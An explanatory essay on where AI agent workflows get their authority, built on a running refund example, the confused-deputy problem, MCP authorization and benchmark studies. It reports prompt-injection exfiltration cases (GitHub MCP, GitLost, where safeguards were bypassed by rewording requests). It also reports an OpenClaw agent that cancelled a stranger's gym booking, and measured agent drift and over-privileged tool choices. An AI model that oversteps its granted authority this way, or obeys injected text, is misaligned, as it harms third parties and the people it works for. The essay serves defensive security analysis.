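# Where the authority of a multi-step AI agent workflow should come from: the approved operation, the agent's account or the person who asked

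## How an automated workflow gets permission to act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call to reach a goal. A tool call is the agent's request to run a named function with given arguments, such as reading a customer's record or sending an email. The workflow is the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and hand-offs the agent carries out for one job. To act, it needs authority, which covers everything it is able and permitted to read, change or send. A permission is one unit of authority, such as the right to read a given database.

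Ordinary software also needs permissions, but a programmer has usually fixed the order of its calls in advance. With an agent, the user states a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it works. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, attribute much of the difficulty of agent access control to this difference. Two routes to the same goal may use different records and services, so permission for one does not necessarily cover the other. Engineers and researchers disagree about where the authority for such a job should come from.

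### A refund, as a running example

In an invented example, a shop clerk asks an agent to refund £40 on order 1182 to the original card and to email the customer. The job takes three tool calls: reading the customer's record, issuing the refund and sending the email. Those three calls, with their targets and limits, are the approved operation. An approved operation is a specific action or set of actions that a person or a policy has reviewed and allowed.

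The agent runs under accounts that allow much more than the approved operation does. The clerk's own rights are broader than the operation but narrower than those of the agent's accounts, and they include seeing the records of the customer on order 1182.

| | Customer records | Refunds | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved operation | the customer on order 1182 | £40 on order 1182, to the original card | that customer |
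| The clerk | 8,000 customers | up to £200 | any address |
| The agent's accounts | 50,000 customers | any order, up to £5,000 | any address |

### From the model's proposal to the service

The language model produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into calls, including any that move money. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a loop in which the model takes in its context and proposes an action by naming an operation and its parameters. An execution layer then dispatches the call, and the result is added to the context for the next step. Once the refund agent has read the customer's record, that record is therefore part of the text the model uses to choose its next call.

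Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month when its maintainers released a new version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification's chapter on tool calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes how a call works. A client on the agent's side asks a server which tools it offers, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The model selects a tool, and the client sends the server a "tools/call" message. The server runs the function, and the client passes the result back to the model.

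For the refund, that message would contain a tool name, perhaps "refund_order", and the arguments 1182 and 40. The protocol also requires the client to state the protocol version, its identity and its capabilities. None of these fields contains the clerk's request or the reason for the call. The July 2026 version removed sessions, so the protocol doesn't link a request to earlier ones. A server that needs that link has to issue an identifier for the model to pass back later.

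The refund may go out without a person seeing it first. The specification recommends that someone always be able to deny a tool call, but it lets the software's developers decide how that interaction works.

### What the service checks

The execution layer sends a credential along with the call. The credential often belongs to a service account, which is assigned to software rather than a person and usually has long-lived permissions. In SC Media's *How the ‘Confused Deputy Problem’ has made a comeback*, Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust writes that shared service accounts in software-delivery pipelines often have persistent access to secrets and production systems. He has products to sell against the problem, but his description is a familiar one. A permission that exists whether or not a task needs it is called a standing permission. For example, the shop's agent has standing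 permission to refund up to £5,000, even when nobody has asked for a refund.

Services commonly accept an access token, a short-lived digital credential that specifies what its holder may do. The token carries scopes, which are labels for broad kinds of access, such as "files:read" or "files:write". Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client that uses tokens must attach one to every request over the web. The server checks that the token is valid, that it was issued for that server, and that its scopes cover the operation. It answers an expired or invalid token with error 401. If the scopes are insufficient, it should answer with error 403 and list the scopes the client lacks.

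Authorization is optional in the protocol, so these rules apply only where a developer has chosen to use them. A server that runs as a local process should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice means whatever keys someone has put there.

A service can also check a call's arguments. The shop's payment service would refuse a £6,000 refund because the account's ceiling is £5,000. But it would allow a £400 refund on order 1183 that nobody asked for, because the token is genuine, the scope is right and the sum is under the ceiling. The service can check the call against the credential, but not against the clerk's request, because it has no record of that request. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish the availability of a tool, which determines what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which determines what it may do.

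### The combined rights as a union of sets

A workflow seldom depends on one credential. Write c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for the credentials that it can use and P(cᵢ) for the set of calls that credential cᵢ permits. The combined rights of the workflow are then the union

R = P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ).

The refund agent has three credentials. P(c₁) contains a read of each of 50,000 customer records, P(c₂) every refund of up to £5,000 on any order, and P(c₃) every email to any address. The approved operation is a far smaller set:

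A = {read the record of the customer on order 1182; refund £40 on order 1182 to the original card; email that customer about the refund}.

Everything in A is also in R, so the job succeeds. R also lets the agent read 49,999 records that the job doesn't need, and its refund ceiling is 125 times the approved sum. If U is what the clerk may do, then A ⊂ U ⊂ R. The agent can read 6.25 times as many records as the clerk and refund 25 times as much, and the clerk could refund five times what this customer is owed. U and R both allow email to any address.

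R lists single calls, so it leaves out what several calls can do together, such as reading a record and then mailing it to an outsider.

The union can also grow while the agent works. Suppose a client holds a token for reading files and tries to write one. The server refuses and names the missing scope. The Model Context Protocol then has the client ask for a new token whose scopes are the union of those it requested before and those the server has just named. If Sₖ is the set of scopes requested so far and Qₖ the set in the latest refusal, the next request is for

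Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ Qₖ.

The rule exists because without the older scopes the client would lose access it needs for its other operations. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, connects the rule with long-running agent workflows, which may need more privileges as new information turns up. Under the same specification, clients should request only the scopes necessary for what they intend to do. These two instructions are in tension over a long job, because even if each request is minimal when the client makes it, the last token covers everything that any step has needed. The server that issues tokens can still refuse a request, and so can a user whom it asks.

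### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two principles, both much older than language models, underlie nearly every position on how far R may exceed A. Saltzer and Schroeder gave them their standard wording in 1975, in a list of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the list in *Principles* for students of computer security.

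Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or an error. Saltzer and Schroeder add that it also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

The least set of privileges an agent needs depends on what counts as its "job". If the job is to handle refunds for the shop, the agent may well need access to at least 50,000 records, but if it is to handle order 1182, it needs only one. The 1975 wording allows both readings, so people who disagree about agents can all appeal to it in good faith. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent can choose among plans that need different resources and disclose different data, so the least set of privileges depends on a plan that may not exist yet when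 someone grants them.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since.

An access token is arguably such a remembered result. When the token was issued, someone decided what the holder may do, and the server later confirms that the decision exists and has not expired. If at noon the shop withdraws the agent's right to issue refunds, a token issued at eleven may keep working until it expires, unless the payment service checks the right again. What counts as one access is also less clear than it was in 1975. As Zhou and Zhang observe, a single agent action may have effects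 in several tools, in other agents and in outside services, and complete mediation would require a check on each protected operation among them.

### Hardy's compiler

Checking every access does not help if the system checks the wrong party's authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) gives the classic example, which he calls "a nearly true story", from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

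Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to its own file in SYSX, so the engineers had given it a "home files license", a right to write to any file in its home directory. SYSX also held the company's billing information. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost.

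Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to name files elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever another was added. Hardy argues that the compiler runs with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own license, and cannot specify which one it is using for a given write. This makes it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate power that is led to use it for someone who lacks that power.

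The refund agent is in the compiler's position. Suppose the clerk, who may refund no more than £200, asks for a refund of £2,000, by mistake or otherwise. The payment service receives the call from the agent's account, which has a ceiling of £5,000, so it pays. Like the file name at Tymshare, the order number identifies the target but doesn't grant the power to act on it.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the change was hard to extend beyond files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a named object, so the ticket both identifies the object and authorizes access to it. A user of the compiler would supply a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and could not supply one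 for a billing file they had no right to open. Hardy had a professional interest in capabilities, since he was senior architect at Key Logic and its operating system, KeyKOS, was built on them. However, his account of the problem is sound even if one doesn't accept capabilities as the solution.

Under the Model Context Protocol's advice, an identifier that links one call to another is "a name, not a capability", so it does not itself grant authority. A server that authenticates its callers should check the caller's authorization on every call. But when the caller is the agent's account, that check returns the same answer that the payment service gave for the £2,000.

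### Four answers

Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorizations the principal, and describe it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. It is not obvious who or what the principal should be in the refund workflow. Engineers and researchers propose four sources for the workflow's authority, and a company can combine them.

One view is that authority belongs to the agent's own account, so the shop decides what its refund agent may do, and the agent's actions are attributed to that account. A second view ties authority to the person who asked, so the agent can do for a clerk only what the clerk may do alone. A third takes authority from the approved operation. An approved £40 refund on order 1182 would let the workflow only read that customer's record, refund the £40 to the original card and email the customer. In the fourth view, a check outside the model decides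 whether to allow each call, based on the task, the calls already made and the source of the data in the call's arguments.

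## How permitted tool calls add up to something nobody approved

The refund workflow is a sequence of calls (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), and it runs to the end if every aᵢ lies in the combined rights R. That condition doesn't cover the order of the calls or the data that passes between them, so a workflow can pass every check and still produce a result that nobody reviewed. Security engineers use the term privilege escalation for gaining the ability to do something that nobody granted. An intruder usually has to defeat a check to do this, but an agent can do it while every check works as intended.

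*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find free meeting slots by looking at a calendar, and to do nothing else. The assistant also has standing permission to use email and internal messaging. It reads the calendar, searches the user's email for context, infers that two meetings conflict and sends a colleague a message to reschedule. Each call is within the assistant's permissions, but the user authorized only the first.

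Zhang and colleagues tested how well simpler checks catch such sequences by building 1,248 workflows, of which a correct check should block 1,008. The best of the simpler checks let 509 of those through. The team designed the workflows around the violations it wanted to study, and it was promoting its own checker, which carries the task's limits forward from one call to the next. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often such sequences occur in practice, but it does show that they are easy to construct and hard for simpler checks to catch.

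### A clerk with the agent's reach

Escalation can take a single tool call. This is Hardy's confused deputy, and it applies to reading data as well as to the £2,000 refund. Through the agent, the clerk can obtain the records of 42,000 customers, which the clerk's own account can't open. The clerk can do this without intending harm or even knowing the limits of their own access rights.

The security vendor Wing Security describes the same thing at a marketing company in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. John, a new hire with deliberately narrow permissions, asks a shared agent to analyse why customers are leaving. The agent returns sensitive details about particular customers that John could not have opened himself. Wing doesn't name the company, which may be hypothetical, and it sells a product that looks for such gaps. But the outcome follows from how shared accounts work, and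 as Wing points out, nobody had misconfigured anything.

The article also notes that the logs attribute the activity to the agent. In the shop, a manager who checked the log later would see that the refund agent had read a customer's record, as it does all day, but not which clerk had asked it to.

### Reading with one tool and sending with another

None of the shop's credentials lists permission to disclose a customer's record to an outsider, but the agent can do so by reading the record and then emailing it. The record system receives a valid read request, and the mail service receives a valid email and has no way to detect that the text came from a customer's file. Restricting the agent to the clerk's rights would put 84% fewer records at risk, but the agent could still disclose the rest, because the clerk can also read records and email any address.

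An agent might take this route because of a prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A customer's record could easily contain text the customer wrote, such as a delivery note. The refund agent also has the combination that lets such an attack steal data, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

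Willison was writing in May 2025 about GitHub, where programmers store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, a note about a bug or a request, in a public repository. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that a malicious issue could lead an agent connected to GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server to reveal private information about its user. The agent leaked this information even though the server gave it access only to repositories that its user could access.

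A 2026 demonstration followed the same pattern with a newer product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets a team describe an automated job in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. On 6 July, Sasi Levi reported in *GitLost* how researchers at the security vendor Noma Security had got such a workflow to publish the contents of a private repository. They opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive, and the workflow had valid permission for every step it then took.

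| Step | What allowed it |
|---|---|
| An outsider opens an issue in a public repository | Anyone may open one |
| An automation assigns the issue, which starts the workflow | The workflow's trigger |
| The agent reads the issue's title and body | The workflow's configuration |
| The agent reads a file in a public repository and one in a private repository | Read access to the organisation's other repositories |
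| The agent posts the contents of both files in a public comment | The workflow's comment tool |

GitHub had safeguards against this kind of leak, but Levi got past them by rewording the request until the model complied. The permissions allowed both the read and the comment, so the safeguards depended on how the model interpreted text. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes the technology consultant Vijendra Malhotra, who concludes that the private repository "was never a security boundary" but an organisational one, which held only while every reader of the code was a human employee.

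Noma sells access control for agents, and the evidence it published comes from a test repository under its own name. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible, not that anyone has stolen code this way. The leak depended on the workflow's broad read access. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a workflow's author can name the repositories an agent may reach. This setting can only narrow access. If the author had listed only the public repository, the agent could not have read the private file.

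GitHub made the product generally available on 28 October 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that agents get read-only permissions by default, and a separate job applies their proposed changes after a scan. A read-only default alone would not have kept the private file private, because reading the file was the harmful step and posting the public comment was the workflow's purpose. Rojas also reports new isolation options, meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. These options address the problem more directly.

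### The right refund on the wrong card

Escalation can also happen inside one legitimate call. Suppose the refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a destination card, and the agent's account limits the amount but not the card. If the agent sends the right amount for the right order to a different card, the payment service accepts the call. The tool, the order and the amount all match what the shop approved, so a log that recorded only those three would look correct.

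An attacker could cause this with a planted instruction, but so could an honest customer. Suppose a customer writes that their old card has expired and asks for the refund on a new one, and the agent sends it there. The request is reasonable, and a cashier might have agreed to it after checking the customer's identity. But the rule that refunds go back to the original card protects the shop against people who claim other customers' money, and the agent has bypassed it without anyone deciding to make an exception.

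In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an executive at the software vendor JumpCloud says that an invoice agent may need to read documents and update selected fields, but that a change to a supplier's bank details should require approval. A general permission to edit records would allow both kinds of update, so permissions have to be set for individual fields.

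### Calls that widen the agent's own rights

Some tool calls enlarge R, which has stayed the same in the examples so far. Suppose an employee once pasted the password for the shop's accounting system into the notes on the customer who placed order 1182. The agent reads that customer's record, as the approved operation allows, and the password is now in its context. If the agent has a tool that can reach the accounting system, the password becomes its fourth credential, c₄, and its combined rights grow from R to R ∪ P(c₄). Nobody granted the new rights, and the shop's list of what the agent can do is now out of date.

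Microsoft (2026) advises companies to treat an AI workflow that processes untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it can also reach secrets, file-reading tools or outside communication channels. Its researchers began investigating after seeing attempted prompt injections in public repositories, aimed at AI workflows from several vendors. Some of the planted text was invisible to people viewing the page. Attackers are therefore already trying to steer such agents, although these attempts don't show that anything was stolen.

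Other agents have the power to change permissions as part of their job. The Hacker News describes personnel agents that grant and remove employees' access across a company's systems, and change-management agents that approve requests and update the settings of live systems. For an agent like this, a list of current permissions understates its reach, because it can also use whatever it is able to grant itself. Let R₀ be the rights it starts with and G(Rₖ) the calls that it could unlock by using the rights in Rₖ. Then

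Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ G(Rₖ),

and the agent's real reach is the set at which this stops growing. The refund agent's three credentials don't let it edit permissions, so for that agent G adds nothing unless a record happens to contain a usable secret. If the shop let it adjust its own refund ceiling, the £5,000 would no longer be a limit.

### A hand-off to an agent with wider rights

Delegation means passing part of one party's authority to another and recording both parties. Agents often hand over work without that record. Suppose the payment service rejects a refund because the original card has been closed, and the refund agent asks the shop's finance agent to settle order 1182 instead. The finance agent can make bank transfers of any size. The request comes from another of the shop's agents and the finance agent's own account passes the bank's check, so it sends the money.

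The refund agent never obtained a new credential, so an audit of its account would show nothing unusual. But the workflow includes hand-offs between agents, so the shop should have counted the finance agent's permissions in R from the start. This is the same problem as when the clerk asked for a record outside their rights, except that software is now using another's authority, and the clerk's original request is one step further away. If the finance agent uses a third agent, that adds another step.

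Zhang and colleagues include amplified delegation among the actions an attacker may induce an agent to propose. But most published tests involve single agents, so there is less evidence on how often hand-offs widen authority than on the other routes.

### A gym booking with no attacker

In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported a case in which nobody was trying to deceive the agent. An Australian man, Andrew, had asked an agent to book him into gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) notes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had been using this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks.

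The agent first reported that it could book classes weeks or months further ahead than the gym allowed (accounts differ on the period). Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. As Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* recounts, the agent replied that it had tested a cancellation on the person in first place, which had gone through and moved Andrew up to third. He asked it to undo the change, but it answered that it could not put the other person back.

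The permissions in this case were less clear-cut than those in the GitHub demonstration. Andrew had given the agent permission to make a booking, but he had not asked it to cancel anyone else's. The gym's system accepted both the early bookings and the cancellation, although the gym had permitted neither. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the website showed members limits that the underlying system did not enforce, and that nothing checked whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. A person using the website might never have discovered this, but the agent did so by trying calls, and it treated a call that succeeded as one it could use.

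The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which publishes the government's cyber-security advice, discussed the report the next day. It linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. ASD put some of the responsibility on online service providers, who it said should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly.

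The story rests largely on what Andrew told one broadcaster and on the agent's messages to him. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. Neither Anthropic, whose model the agent used, nor the maker of the booking software responded to requests for comment. According to IBTimes UK, the Australian offences that might cover such conduct require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorized, but Andrew had only asked about a place in a class.

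### Authorization drift

One incident can't show whether agents overreach often. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, set out to measure it. By authorization drift they mean an agent going beyond what its task allows while it pursues the user's goal, with no attacker involved. (Zhang and colleagues use the same term for cases with an attacker too.) Cao and colleagues define the boundary of a task as

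B = (D, T, S, H),

where D is the data the agent may access, T the tools it may use, S the scope of the task and H how long it may continue. An agent drifts if at least one of its calls crosses B and no outside instruction led it to do so. The refund agent would cross D by reading other customers' records for comparison, T by using a tool meant for something else, S by adding a £10 voucher as an apology, and H by returning the next day to see whether the customer had replied.

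The Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 samples in seven areas of work, including finance and e-commerce. Each sample gives an agent a task, a set of simulated tools, a way to finish within the authorization boundary, and several tempting ways to exceed it. In one case, the task is to draft a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact details it needs, but it could also search private customer histories and a manager's mailbox to write a fuller message. The permitted calls return data that makes such a step look natural but contains no instruction to take it.

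Cao and colleagues ran 13 models and collected 25,207 trajectories, that is, records of complete runs. A rule compared each call with a list of violations, and another language model judged whether the agent had finished the task. The six models with the highest success rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, each completed at least 90% of their runs and drifted in 43% to 61% of them. Some of the results were:

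| Model | Task success | Drift | Success without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.923 | 0.571 | 0.399 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.925 | 0.605 | 0.370 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.919 | 0.434 | 0.527 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.825 | 0.236 | 0.627 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.269 | 0.029 | 0.251 |

Llama-4-Maverick almost never drifted, but it also rarely finished its tasks. Ministral-3-14B, a model of middling ability, had the highest rate of success without drift. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest Qwen model drifted about as often as the largest. The test included no models from OpenAI or Google.

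The three models that drifted in more than half of their runs also did so consistently. If a task produced drift at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of attempts. The most common failure was collecting too much data, usually in the first half of a run. Doing extra tasks and taking extra time came later. A refund agent with this habit would read more customer data than the refund required before issuing it, and P(c₁) would permit every read.

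Most of the tasks did not force the agents to drift outside the boundary. Cao and colleagues found that on 86.18% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run by one of eight models had succeeded without drift. This is a generous test of whether a task could be done within the boundary, because a single clean run by any of the eight models is enough.

Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and deliberately built temptations into it, so the drift rates don't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use. They also had two models run every candidate sample four times each, and a sample passed the automatic check only if at least two of those eight runs drifted. One of the two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest drift rate in the main results. The other, Llama-3.3-70B, drifted in only 17% of its runs, so this selection can't fully explain Qwen's high rate.

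A human audit of 20 randomly chosen samples raises a more serious doubt. The auditor found every instruction natural, but judged the compliant path feasible in only 14 of the 20 samples (70%). With so few samples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 48% and 85%. If 30% of all the tasks had no compliant path and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted on every one of them, those tasks would account for 0.30 of its drift rate of 0.571. The problem would then be smaller than the headline figures suggest, but the remaining 0.27 would still come from tasks that the model could have finished within the boundary.

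Cao and colleagues derive the boundary from the simulated environment's policy and from "implicit professional norms", and language models wrote the scenarios and marked the violations. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether it is wrong to look at a customer's history before writing to them, so a particular employer may have welcomed some of the runs that count as drift. The benchmark can also miss violations, because its rule recognizes only those that the scenario's design anticipated. It doesn't cover agents that delegate to other agents.

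### Choosing the more powerful tool

An agent may also have a choice between two tools that would both do the job, one of which has far more power. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which one agents choose, using 544 scenarios that each had a task and six simulated tools. Three of the tools had lower privileges and three had higher ones, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a validation step. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that all six tools could complete the task, so no agent needed the higher privileges.

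Each agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues simulated ordinary technical problems by making calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Temporary errors made a large difference even among the models with low rates. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. About nine in ten of its over-privileged choices came after a failure.

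Suppose the shop's payment service offers one tool for refunding a single order and another for refunding many orders at once, and the agent's account is allowed to use both. The first tool times out, so the agent uses the second. The payment service accepts the call, and the customer gets the £40. But a mistake in the arguments could now affect hundreds of orders instead of one.

Some of these choices may not be mistakes. An agent that has seen two tools fail doesn't know that the errors are temporary, and a human operator under pressure might try the third tool or call an administrator. Yang and colleagues also used simulated tools that were perfect substitutes for one another, which real tools seldom are. Their count is a better measure of how readily an agent gives up on the narrower option than of the harm that follows.

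Claude Sonnet 4.6 had very different results in the two studies, with less than 10% over-privileged choices in one and 57% drift in the other. The studies' different designs probably explain much of the gap. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, the broader tool gets the agent nothing that the narrower one wouldn't, while in Cao and colleagues' scenarios, the forbidden step yields information that could improve the result. This model, at least, seems to take extra power less readily than extra data, so a low rate of over-privileged tool choices is weak evidence that it will keep to one customer's record.

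Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from choosing more powerful tools than it needs. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two small models. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool reduced that rate in other models, though by less once tools began to fail. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, but the model's credentials would still have allowed the remaining over-privileged choices.

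## The view that authority belongs to the agent's own account

The most direct way to limit the refund agent's access is to give it an account with fewer rights. On this view, a company should treat an agent much as it treats a new employee or a new piece of software. The company defines the job, creates an account with the rights for that job and makes someone responsible for it. The agent may then make any call the account permits. The company may record who asked, but that doesn't change what the agent may do.

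Many of the failures described so far involved accounts whose permissions nobody had kept to a minimum. A supporter of this view can fairly reply that these failures are evidence against badly managed accounts, and that a well-managed one would have prevented much of the damage.

### An account with an owner and a role

In July 2026 Microsoft advised companies to treat every agent as a principal with its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose. The owner assigns roles to the agent. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator attaches to an account. Microsoft wants each role to match a small unit of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", rather than a team or a place on the organisation chart. It also recommends separate roles for reading and writing, and an extra approval for actions like deletion or export.

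The company also decides which tools the agent can call, which Microsoft calls tool binding. These tools can allow less than the permissions behind them. For example, if the shop's refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and its code always pays the original card, neither a planted instruction nor a customer's request can get the agent to pay a different card.

Microsoft would keep the agent's identity permanent but would not make all of its permissions permanent. When a workflow needs more than the basic role allows, the agent gets the extra rights just in time and loses them when the workflow ends.

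Much of the appeal is administrative. Companies already have procedures for staff who join, change jobs and leave, and Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* applies them to agents. Someone approves a package of permissions, the package expires after a set time, and a responsible person can suspend the agent at once. But Microsoft warns that a rule such as "All users must use MFA", which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, can accidentally block agents. Microsoft also sells the identity system that would hold these accounts.

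A limit on the agent's account still works when someone has persuaded the model to try something forbidden. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an analyst directed an agent to investigate a server. The agent had read-only access, and the operating system enforced a list of permitted commands. The model refused to open the file that stores the system's password data. When asked to analyse a program's memory map, which sounded like ordinary forensic work, it agreed after a few attempts, but the operating system blocked the command. The demonstration promoted Okta's own product, but any system that checks commands outside the model should have the same advantage.

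### The agent as a workload

To have its own account, an agent must be able to prove which agent it is. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it could do so with existing standards. The six authors, who work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. They start from the claim that an agent is a workload, meaning a running piece of software that has to identify itself to other systems.

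They require each agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential must carry an expiry time and should be short-lived. Static keys, which work for anyone who holds them, are an "antipattern" because they don't show which agent is calling and are hard to replace. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. (This rule wouldn't have helped with the accounting password in the customer's notes, which reached the model as data.)

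An agent that acts on its own behalf gets permission in three steps:

1. It uses its credential to prove its identity to an authorization server.
2. The server applies the company's policy and returns an access token that identifies the agent.
3. The agent presents the token to a service, which decides whether to allow the call.

No person takes part in any of these steps. The draft also covers agents that act for a user, so it supports this view without requiring it.

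Lombardo, who wrote the draft with Kasselman and others, argues in *Assembly Required* that engineers already have most of the standards they need and only lack a guide to combining them. By September 2026 the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, which is still work in progress. Members supported the draft but had reservations. According to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer said in June that it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left the authorization part unclear. Justin Richer, who chaired the meeting, asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload, since the draft should cover only agents that do.

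Richer's question addresses the weak point in the analogy. Lombardo himself notes that an agent chooses its calls through reasoning that did not exist when the company deployed it. A reviewer can work out which calls an ordinary program will make by reading it, but can work out only which calls an agent's account would allow.

### A job with no clerk

The case for the agent's own account is strongest when nobody is present to make a request. Suppose the shop's agent runs at two each morning, refunds the £4 delivery charge on every parcel the courier has reported late, and emails the customers. The manager who set this up may since have left the company. If authority belongs to the account, the agent may issue these refunds because the shop gave its account the right to. If authority had to come from the person who asked, the shop would first have to establish who, if anyone, that was.

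The account also gives an investigator one actor to look for and one owner to contact. Supporters of this view can still include people in the log. Microsoft recommends recording the agent, its role, the resource, the action and, where there is one, the user on whose behalf the agent acted. Kasselman and colleagues require much the same fields. The shop can therefore log which clerk asked for the refund on order 1182, even though the clerk's rights played no part in authorizing it.

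Okta considers a service account the wrong model because an agent usually acts on a particular person's instructions, and the access record should identify both the agent and the person. This objection is strong in the case of the clerk's refund, where a name in the log would not stop the clerk from using rights they don't have. It is much weaker for the night run.

### How a tight role grows

Suppose the shop takes Microsoft's advice and replaces the refund agent's accounts with a single account that has a narrow role. The role allows refunds of up to £200 each to the 2,000 customers whose orders are recent enough.

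| | Customer records | Refunds | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved operation | the customer on order 1182 | £40 on order 1182, to the original card | that customer |
| Tight role | 2,000 customers with recent orders | up to £200 on those orders, to the original card | addresses on those customers' records |
| Shared account | 50,000 customers | any order, up to £5,000 | any address |

Here the shared account has the rights the agent had before, and several of the shop's workflows may use it. The tight role is a large improvement, because the payment service now refuses the clerk's £2,000 refund and the £400 refund on order 1183 that nobody requested. An attacker can no longer receive a customer's record by email unless they have recently bought something from the shop. The agent can still refund £200 on order 1182 instead of £40, or refund £40 on order 1183 if that order is recent. It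 can also read 1,999 records that the job doesn't need, some of which may belong to customers the clerk can't look up.

The agent does well, so the shop gives it three more tasks.

| Task | Customer records | Largest refund | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 2,000 customers with recent orders | £200 | the customer |
| Warranty claim on an old order | any of 50,000 customers | £200 | the customer |
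| Cancelled trade order | 300 trade customers | £5,000 | the customer |
| Card dispute | customers with a dispute | none | bank staff, at any address |
| One role for all four | 50,000 customers | £5,000 | any address |

The combined role has the same access as the shared account the shop had got rid of, even though nobody was careless and a manager could have reviewed each addition and found it necessary.

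Write N(t) for the calls that task t needs and L for the calls that the role allows. An agent with m tasks can do all of them only if

L ⊇ N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₘ).

Each new task can therefore widen the gap between L and what an ordinary refund requires, even if L is as small as the condition permits. In practice L is usually larger than that, because a role often has one refund limit and one email rule for all its tasks. The combined role lets the agent refund £5,000 to an ordinary customer, which none of the four tasks requires. It also lets the agent read any customer's record, using access meant for warranty claims, and send it to any address, using permission meant for card disputes. The role may satisfy the principle of least privilege for the agent as a whole while violating it for every job.

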